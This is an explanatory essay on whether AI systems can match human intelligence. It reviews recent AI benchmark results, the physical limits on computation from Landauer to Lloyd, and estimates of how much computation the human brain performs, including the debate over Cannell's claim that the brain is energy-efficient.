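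Unsolved problems protect better against memorisation, since a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results of this kind, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proposed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Independent experts have not confirmed all of these results, but a computer has checked the proof of the conjecture.

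Landgrebe and Smith accept that a faulty benchmark does not prove that machines lack an ability. But they predict that AI systems would fail if tests used non-ergodic data that developers had never seen and could not optimise for, and if the testers kept renewing the data. Their reason is that AI systems cannot cope with sequences missing from their training material. The private games and the unsolved problems come fairly close to such a test, and AI systems have improved rapidly on both. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that neither is non-ergodic in their sense, because the games have fixed rules and a valid proof stays valid. But then they could no longer claim that novelty alone is enough to make a machine fail.

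### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures ability by a "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026. METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

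The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not mean that ability is growing steadily.

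In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

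METR's report on Anthropic from the same month estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains a related limitation of this estimate: it covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Work inside companies is messier still, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than in benchmarks. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. This is good evidence against treating a time horizon as a measure of general ability, but slow growth in an ability doesn't show that machines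 can never have it.

### Judgement, memory, bodies and data

The weakness in judgement that METR found probably comes partly from how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. People also learn judgement from slow and unclear feedback, so the models' weakness is a reason to look for better training methods, not evidence that judgement requires living tissue.

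Present systems are also weak at continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills through experience. A language model's trained settings normally stay fixed after its release, so it loses what it works out in a conversation unless other software saves it. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much saved records can help within a task, but they are a limited substitute for learning that changes the model itself. Burnell and colleagues add that the available tests of learning, attention and social ability have large gaps.

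PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This is real work outside a laboratory, but a production line is far more predictable than an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result is only weak evidence against LeCun's complaint that robots cannot do what a cat can.

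Machines need far more data than people do. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, evolution has given them inborn assumptions that help them learn, and the model learns about far more subjects than any child does.

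Astra's game results seem to suggest the opposite. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Extensive training may have taught it how to learn quickly, much as evolution prepared children to do so. But the test counts only actions within a game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, people could still be more intelligent than Astra, even though it needs fewer actions.

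### Which arguments do the results weaken?

The results most clearly weaken the claim that learned systems can only repeat what they were trained on. They also weaken the argument from the no-free-lunch theorems that a machine must be narrow, since one model can now do well in programming, mathematics and unfamiliar games. Penrose's expectation about mathematics looks less plausible too, although his formal argument does not depend on test scores.

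Language models predict what people write far better than chance, whereas van Rooij and colleagues' theorem requires a method to do only slightly better than chance. This supports Guerzhoy's objection that human behaviour may be much easier to learn than the hardest cases in the proof, but it does not show that a model can learn the whole range of human behaviour.

Their claim that AI systems are "at best decoys" is harder to test, because it is about whether the systems resemble human minds, and good scores cannot show that. ARC Prize observed Astra inventing a compact algebraic shorthand to keep track of the games. Few people would play that way, so Astra could be a poor model of human thought. But if general intelligence means doing well at a very wide range of tasks, a system could have it without resembling a human mind.

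The results barely affect Roli and colleagues' argument about open-ended life. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal, but a designer chose that goal in advance. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

No benchmark could settle this argument, because a benchmark needs tasks and a scoring rule, and Roli and colleagues are concerned with uses and goals that nobody can list in advance. If a machine passed, they could answer that its designers had already defined what counted as success, and a failure would not rule out a later machine passing. Years of unscripted work in unfamiliar places would be better evidence that machines can improvise, but it would not show that a machine had needs of its own, which Roli and colleagues consider the source of an organism's goals.

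## What limits does physics set on any computer?

The laws of physics limit every computer, whether it is made of neurons or chips and whatever task it is doing. They set a minimum energy for some operations and limit how fast a computer can run and how much it can store.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. His argument uses entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in. According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy can move from one place to another, but on average the total never falls.

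Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0:

1. Before the reset, the cell has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin).
2. After the reset, the cell has one possible state, so its entropy is 0.
3. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing heat, and the heat equals T times the entropy. So the reset releases at least kT ln 2.

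At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor in a fairly recent chip uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025). That is more than 30,000 times the limit.

The reset counts as erasure because nobody can work out from the final 0 what the cell held before. Many ordinary operations also lose information. AND outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. NOT swaps 0 and 1 and loses no information, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

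Some critics object that the argument assumes the second law and so can't be used to defend it. Bormashenko (2025), in *Landauer's Principle*, reviews their objections and considers the debate far from over. The objection matters to physicists trying to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, could not break the second law. It matters much less for computers, because much other evidence supports the second law.

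### Tests with a single bead

Erasing one bit releases too little heat to measure easily, so Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, calculated the heat from the movements of a glass bead 2 micrometres wide in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points held the bead in one of two wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the right, and raised the barrier again. The bead ended up in the right well in up to about 95% of cycles, wherever it had started.

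They typically averaged over more than 600 cycles. The mean heat fell as they slowed the cycle down, and levelled off at about the Landauer limit. In single runs the heat could be below the limit, or even negative, when random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead the right way. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) estimate in *Information and thermodynamics*, a longer account of the experiment, that the mean heat levels off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT.

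In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer used a higher barrier to make the erasure complete, and added a control. Erasing the bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. When they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but let the particle settle in either well, the work was only 0.05 kT. The control is the more informative result because it shows that the work goes into erasing the bit, not moving the barrier. Neither experiment's measurements include the energy used by its cameras and computers, which was far greater.

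### Speed and reliability cost extra

The bead releases the minimum heat only if it moves extremely slowly, since dragging it faster through the water creates more friction. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, use a general formula for the least energy that an irreversible operation needs if it lasts τ seconds:

energy per operation = kT ln 2 + a/τ

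The constant a depends on the device. For Intel's Xeon Phi processor they estimate it at 2.3 kT-seconds. Suppose a computer with this value of a must do a billion operations in one second:

- one processor, with a billionth of a second per operation: 0.69 kT + 2.3 billion kT
- a billion processors, with a full second per operation: 0.69 kT + 2.3 kT = about 3 kT

The single processor uses about 770 million times as much energy for the same work.

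No real machine could save that much. Some steps must wait for others' results, processors must exchange data, and a billion processors would need supporting equipment that uses power even when the processors are idle. Konopik and colleagues still find that parallel machines have an advantage on large problems, unless coordination work grows too quickly with the number of processors. The constant a also depends on the hardware and could become much smaller. The lowest value Konopik and colleagues know of, from magnetic molecules at about 1 kelvin, is roughly a billion times smaller than the Xeon Phi's when both are measured in joule-seconds.

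Reliability also takes energy. If a reset works only 90% of the time, the cell is still partly random, and the minimum heat is 0.37 kT instead of the 0.69 kT for a perfect reset. A reliable memory also needs a high barrier between its states. In the bead experiments, the bead would cross a barrier of 2.2 kT in about 10 seconds and one of 8 kT in about 3,000 seconds. Each additional kT multiplies the time by about 2.7, so a barrier of 20 kT would hold the bead for roughly 15 years. A machine can recover the energy it uses to raise a barrier, but only if it works slowly.

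### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased anything would avoid the Landauer limit. In 1973, Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that such a computer could carry out any computation.

One suitable component is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which don't change. Passing the three bits through the gate again restores their original values.

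A long program built from such gates leaves behind a record of all its intermediate results, and erasing the record would release the heat that the gates had saved. Bennett's solution has three stages:

1. Run the program reversibly, keeping the record.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which undoes the record step by step without erasing it.

Bennett's approach takes only about twice as many steps as the original program, but the record it keeps may need an enormous amount of memory. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* identifies memory as the real limitation of this approach.

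In 1989, Bennett published a method that saves only occasional checkpoints. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes it as a game with pebbles on a row of squares. Each square is a stage of the program and each pebble is a checkpoint. A player may place or remove a pebble on the first square at any time, but on any other square only if the square before it has a pebble. The aim is to finish with one pebble, on the last square.

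With four squares, the obvious strategy is to place pebbles on 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then remove 3, 2 and 1. That takes seven moves and four pebbles. Bennett's strategy takes nine moves but needs only three pebbles: place 1, place 2, remove 1, place 3, place 4, remove 3, place 1, remove 2, remove 1. The difference is much greater on longer rows.

| Stages | Obvious strategy | Bennett's strategy |
|---|---|---|
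| 4 | 7 moves, 4 pebbles | 9 moves, 3 pebbles |
| 1,024 | 2,047 moves, 1,024 pebbles | 59,049 moves, 11 pebbles |

Other versions of the method need fewer moves. For a program that takes time T and memory S, *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) states that a reversible version can run in time of order T^(1+ε), where ε can be small, and memory of order S log T. The reversible version can use even less memory if it runs for exponentially longer. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* left open whether any method could keep both time and memory close to those of the original program.

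Experiments support the idea that computing without erasure can lose less energy than kT ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes one in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing known information and lost well below this limit.

But reversible machines still use energy. For a reversible machine, the term kT ln 2 disappears from Konopik and colleagues' formula, but a/τ remains. For the billion operations above, the parallel machine's energy use would fall from 3 kT to 2.3 kT per operation, and the single processor's would hardly change. These figures leave out the extra steps that reversibility requires.

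Correcting random errors also takes energy, because the machine must eventually erase the information about what went wrong. By Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a machine that makes one error in every 1,000 operations must use at least 1% of the Landauer limit per operation. The energy used per step can approach zero only as the machine becomes very slow and almost free of errors.

### Energy limits speed

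Quantum theory sets a speed limit that also applies to reversible machines. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) defines an elementary step of computation as a move to a new state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the old one. A quantum state that changes over time is a combination of parts with different energies. Each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by Planck's constant, h (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), so the parts get out of step and the state changes.

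In the simplest case, there are two equal parts with energies 0 and 2E, so the average energy is E. The second part oscillates 2E/h times per second, and the state becomes fully distinguishable from the original after half an oscillation:

shortest time for a step = ½ × h/2E = h/4E

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a system's average energy, measured above the lowest it can have, limits how fast it can change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. One joule allows at most 6 × 10³³ flips per second between two such states, or 3 × 10³³ steps per second through a long series of new ones. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor runs proportionally slower.

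Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined the energy in matter, mc², with quantum uncertainty to get a maximum of mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd reports that critics found several faults in this reasoning, including a misinterpretation of the uncertainty principle. The Margolus-Levitin bound has a sound proof and allows four times as many flips per second for each kilogram.

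### Storage and signals

Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on information by thinking about black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Suppose a small, light object could have unlimited entropy. Dropping it into a black hole would remove all that entropy from the outside world while hardly enlarging the hole, so total entropy would fall. To prevent this, an object with energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

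2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light and ħ is h ÷ 2π. One kilogram in a sphere of one litre, with a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold no more than 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

The speed of light limits how quickly one part of a computer can use another part's results. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres. A machine whose parts work much faster than signals can cross it must therefore do most of its work in parallel, though the delay doesn't limit the total number of operations.

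### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd used these bounds to calculate the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do:

- energy: mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules
- speed: 4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second
- memory: about 2 × 10³¹ bits

The memory is far below Bekenstein's limit because Lloyd estimated how much information radiation filling a litre would actually hold.

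At 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, a 1,000-watt AI chip could do at most 10¹⁹ logical operations per second. Lloyd's computer would be about 5 × 10³¹ times faster. Manufacturers quote lower figures, roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a leading chip, because one floating-point operation takes many logical ones. Chips are so much slower than Lloyd's computer partly because nearly all of their energy is locked up in their mass, and partly because they use huge numbers of electrons for each bit.

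Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, and it would resemble a nuclear explosion at about a billion degrees. Even if errors were very rare, removing them at full speed would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that ordinary matter, with one bit on each of about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. That is still 10²¹ times as many as the chip.

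### How secure are the bounds?

| Bound | Value | Does it apply to reversible machines? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at 310 K | Only when they erase something | The second law and direct experiments |
| Finite-time cost | a/τ per operation | Yes | Theory and experiments, but a depends on the device |
| Margolus-Levitin | 6 × 10³³ flips per second per joule | Yes | A proof from standard quantum theory |
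| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | Yes | A disputed derivation |
| Bekenstein | 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius | Yes | An argument from black-hole entropy, which nobody has measured |
| Speed of light | 30 centimetres per nanosecond | Yes | Very thorough testing |

Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the Margolus-Levitin bound allows. His one-kilogram computer is an extrapolation because it assumes the same control over matter at a billion degrees. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity would lower such a machine's maximum speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. For ordinary matter, its estimate is 10³⁹ operations per second, only a factor of ten below Lloyd's, so the estimates for less extreme machines seem more reliable.

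### Does a brain have finitely many states?

The bounds on storage and speed also support an argument that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does:

1. A brain has finite size and energy, so by the Bekenstein bound it has finitely many distinguishable states.
2. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, it can pass through only finitely many of them in a lifetime.
3. A finite table could therefore list, for every state and every input from the senses, how likely each next state is.
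4. A computer with enough memory could follow this table, so it could behave as the brain does.

The Bekenstein bound for a 1.4-kilogram brain with a radius of 7 centimetres is about 2.5 × 10⁴² bits. A quantum system can also be in a superposition of distinguishable states, but a computer can approximate these superpositions to any desired precision.

If the physics is right, these bounds are a strong reply to Lucas and Penrose, because a problem can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many cases. No program can tell for every program whether it will halt, but a program could store the answers for any finite list of programs in a table. A mathematician considers only finitely many statements in a lifetime. Penrose could answer that his unknown law of physics might break the bounds, or that no algorithm could work out what to put in the table. The second answer is logically correct,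 since a table can exist without anyone having a method for filling it in, but it concerns how people could discover the right program, not whether one exists.

The argument is almost no help in building a simulation. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity is included. A system with only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ states, so nobody could write out the table for a brain. A practical simulation would need compact rules, which the argument does not supply. Nor does it solve Landgrebe and Smith's problem of measuring a brain's particles. The same reasoning applies to a stone of the same size and mass, so we can infer very little about how much computing a brain does from its number of possible states.

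## How much does the brain compute, and how close is it to the physical limits?

The brain's cells, abilities and energy use are better guides to how much it computes than the number of states it could be in. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted an estimate of the brain's computation to help forecast when AI might perform the tasks people can. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it.

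Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every cognitive task that a brain can do. He did not try to count the brain's own operations, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. He compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer who studies the steel bridge might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but could not rule out a design that needs fewer.

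### Counting the signals between neurons

The mechanistic method estimates the cost of imitating the brain's cells closely enough to perform the same tasks. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Carlsmith starts by counting these events:

- synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵
- average spikes arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
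- total: 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second

In the simplest models, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. In a real neuron, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and one engineer allows 40 operations for modeling that alone. Carlsmith assumes between 1 and 100 operations for each spike a neuron receives, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

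The computer must also work out when each of about 10¹¹ neurons fires. A simple threshold rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron. The range for the whole brain is therefore again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons and would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

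Many earlier estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons fire up to 100 times per second. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. A rate of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

Carlsmith's range depends heavily on counting operations at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a simulation had to update every synapse once per millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

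The method can also give a figure that is far too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied it to the V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip can do. Modeling every neuron may be too detailed in the same way, since the brain often seems to use large groups of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity.

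### Tasks, energy and communication

The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second and multiplied by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10⁴ per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.

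Carlsmith lists earlier writers' functional estimates, which range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. He gives this method less weight than the mechanistic one because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also suggest higher numbers.

The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit:

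20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. This limit could be a poor guide to the FLOP/s that a computer would need to match the brain, because some of the brain's steps might not erase anything, and a physical process that uses little energy can take a lot of computation to simulate. A falling leaf uses hardly any energy, for example, but accurately simulating the air around it takes an enormous number of FLOPs. Carlsmith accepts that the method is not conclusive, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this limit.

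The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, measured this by the number of network links a system can follow per second, and estimated between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for the brain. The computers it examined performed about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 1.7 × 10⁹ links they followed per second. At that ratio, the lower estimate for the brain corresponds to about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the group's upper figure is about 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith had not vetted these figures, and there is no strong reason to expect brains to have the same ratio of FLOP/s to communication as computers.

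| Method | Starting point | Result in FLOP/s or similar units |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synaptic events and firing neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Computers that do the work of one brain region | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ in earlier estimates, with some newer models higher |
| Limit | Energy use and the Landauer limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Links followed per second | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

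Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He is a philosopher by training and warns that none of the evidence is conclusive. The experts who agreed to talk to him may also have been more sympathetic to low figures than most experts are.

A single leading AI chip can now do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or more. This does not mean it could do what a brain does, because Carlsmith's figure assumes the machine also has enough memory and can access it quickly. The machine would also need the right software, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it.

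### Is a neuron a deep network?

Dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals, are the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to imitate the neuron's firing. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen or weaken each other, and a branch can produce its own spikes. Simple models omit these effects and add up all the inputs at the cell body.

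This might add very little to the total. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and the threshold rule that turns the sum into an output takes 10.

- no branches: 1,000 additions + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs
- ten branches, each with its own threshold rule: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The branched neuron can do more interesting things with only 11% more computing. Because dendrites divide like a tree, a neuron can't have more branch calculations than inputs, which limits the extra computing per update. But if a computer had to update every branch each millisecond, instead of only when spikes arrived, the branches could raise total computing a hundredfold or more.

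David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence for a much higher computing requirement in 2020. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of one type of cortical neuron responds to its inputs. This took a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's calculation uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond to incoming signals in a strongly nonlinear way, from the neuron model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

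The result is good evidence that simple models leave something out, but poor evidence that the brain needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that a smaller network might work as well. They imitated a simulated neuron, and no one knows whether the brain's tasks depend on reproducing a neuron's voltage and spikes so exactly. As a better test, they proposed trying to teach a living neuron of this type something a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits.

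The brain's energy use is another reason to doubt that it performs 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that rate, a 20-watt brain would use 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, only about three times the Landauer limit for one bit. Measurements show that neurons use far more energy than that for each bit they handle. The size of Beniaguev and colleagues' network is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to imitate a neuron with that kind of network than of how many operations the neuron performs.

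### Learning and glia

The brain also changes its synapses as it learns. Nobody knows exactly how, so Carlsmith uses known learning methods as a guide to how much computation this takes. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward one. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps three to five operations per change. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps stop new memories from overwriting old ones. That might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

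Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, which leaves his overall range unchanged. Lennie's energy figures give this some support, because more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. But energy use is an uncertain guide to the amount of computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. Ion channels greatly outnumber synapses, so learning could then require much more computation.

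Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, probably matter less. Some glia help process information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes build up evidence that the animal's actions are not working and then make it change its behaviour. But the brain has about one glial cell per neuron according to better counts, not ten as biologists long believed. If imitating a glial cell took as much computation as imitating a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the total. One study estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, so glia are unlikely to do most of the brain's computing.

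### Ten bits a second

The brain's output is tiny compared with any of these figures. A fast typist produces about ten characters of English per second, each carrying only about one bit because readers can usually guess it from the preceding text. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected estimates for many human activities, including video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, and concluded in 2024 that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second. Meister had earlier suggested to Carlsmith a range of 10 to 40 bits per second for various movements.

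Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second limits how much people can express or decide in a given time, but not how much computing they need to do it. It therefore doesn't show that a small computer could replace the brain. A short answer can take a great deal of computing to find. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time, although anyone could type them out in minutes. The figure also leaves out most of what a brain must be ready for. A driver who does nothing for an hour produces almost no information, but has been checking the road for hazards the whole time.

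### Estimates since 2020

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* assumes about half an event per second at each synapse and fewer than ten operations per event, which implies roughly 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ma and Guo's *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) gives two maximum estimates, 1.7 × 10¹⁸ and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The higher one is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

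Cannell disagrees with Ma and Guo by a factor of thousands about how much the brain computes, but all three claim that it works close to a physical limit. If they are right, even a perfectly designed machine could not do the same work with much less energy. Yudkowsky instead thinks the brain uses about a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

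Cannell argues that the switches in a useful machine must use more energy than the Landauer limit. By his formula, a switch that uses 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer limit at room temperature, gives the wrong result 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate falls to 1%, and reliable digital circuits need about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

His next step is to treat a wire as a chain of tiny switches about a nanometre long, each of which uses this much energy to pass on a bit. That comes to about 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. A brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. If each stretch carries 10 bits per second, the minimum power is

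10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

With less reliable signals, it could fall to about 0.1 watts.

Cannell separately estimates the energy that synapses need. He treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier whose signal strength is the number of ions that cross a membrane. This number varies randomly by roughly its square root. With 100,000 ions, the variation is about 300, or 0.3%, which is just small enough to distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number. Moving that many ions takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the brain's synapses would need between 0.1 and 1 watts.

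The brain uses 10 to 20 watts for everything it does, including keeping its cells alive. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the physical limit for a machine of its size, and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size, because a smaller machine would need less wire.

The estimate for synapses depends heavily on their precision. To halve the random variation, a synapse needs four times as many ions, so each additional bit of precision quadruples the energy. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse at about 5 bits, not 8. If every synapse had 5 bits, the minimum would be 64 times lower, between about 2 and 16 milliwatts. He answers that synapses vary and that the few precise ones account for most of the energy. That may be right, but then the result depends on how many synapses have 8 bits, which can't be determined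 from these averages.

### The reply

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects to each part of his calculation and argues that he is describing engineers' habits rather than laws of physics.

- **Reliability:** A dependable bit may need 1 electronvolt to hold it in place, but a machine can get most of that back when it erases the bit. Only the Landauer limit has to become heat.
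- **Synapses:** Nothing obliges a machine to multiply with crowds of ions. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally and discarding them erases 16 bits, which costs at least 0.32 electronvolts, about 19,000 times less than Cannell's 6,000.
- **Wires:** Moving a bit does not erase it, so it has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

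The first objection has experimental support, since Jun and colleagues' complete erasures used only about 0.02 electronvolts on average, although a fast machine would use more. The argument about wires is also correct in principle, although signals in practical wires do lose energy. Cannell acknowledged that light and superconductors can carry signals with much less loss, but considered them impractical over the short distances inside a chip. According to the reply, superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and future engineers might invent something else.

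In the discussion that followed, Cannell said that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers and had never denied that reversible ones could do better. When a commenter said that his usual wording left out this restriction and made the claim sound much stronger than it was, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

His claim is still too broad if it is limited to irreversible computation. The digital multiplication in the reply is irreversible, because it erases all 16 of its input bits, yet the minimum energy it needs is far below his figure. His bound applies to machines that throw away the full energy of every signal, as neurons and today's chips do. He may well be roughly right about such machines, which would help predict the next few generations of hardware. But his bound doesn't show that physics forbids a machine that does the brain's work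 on a thousandth of the power.

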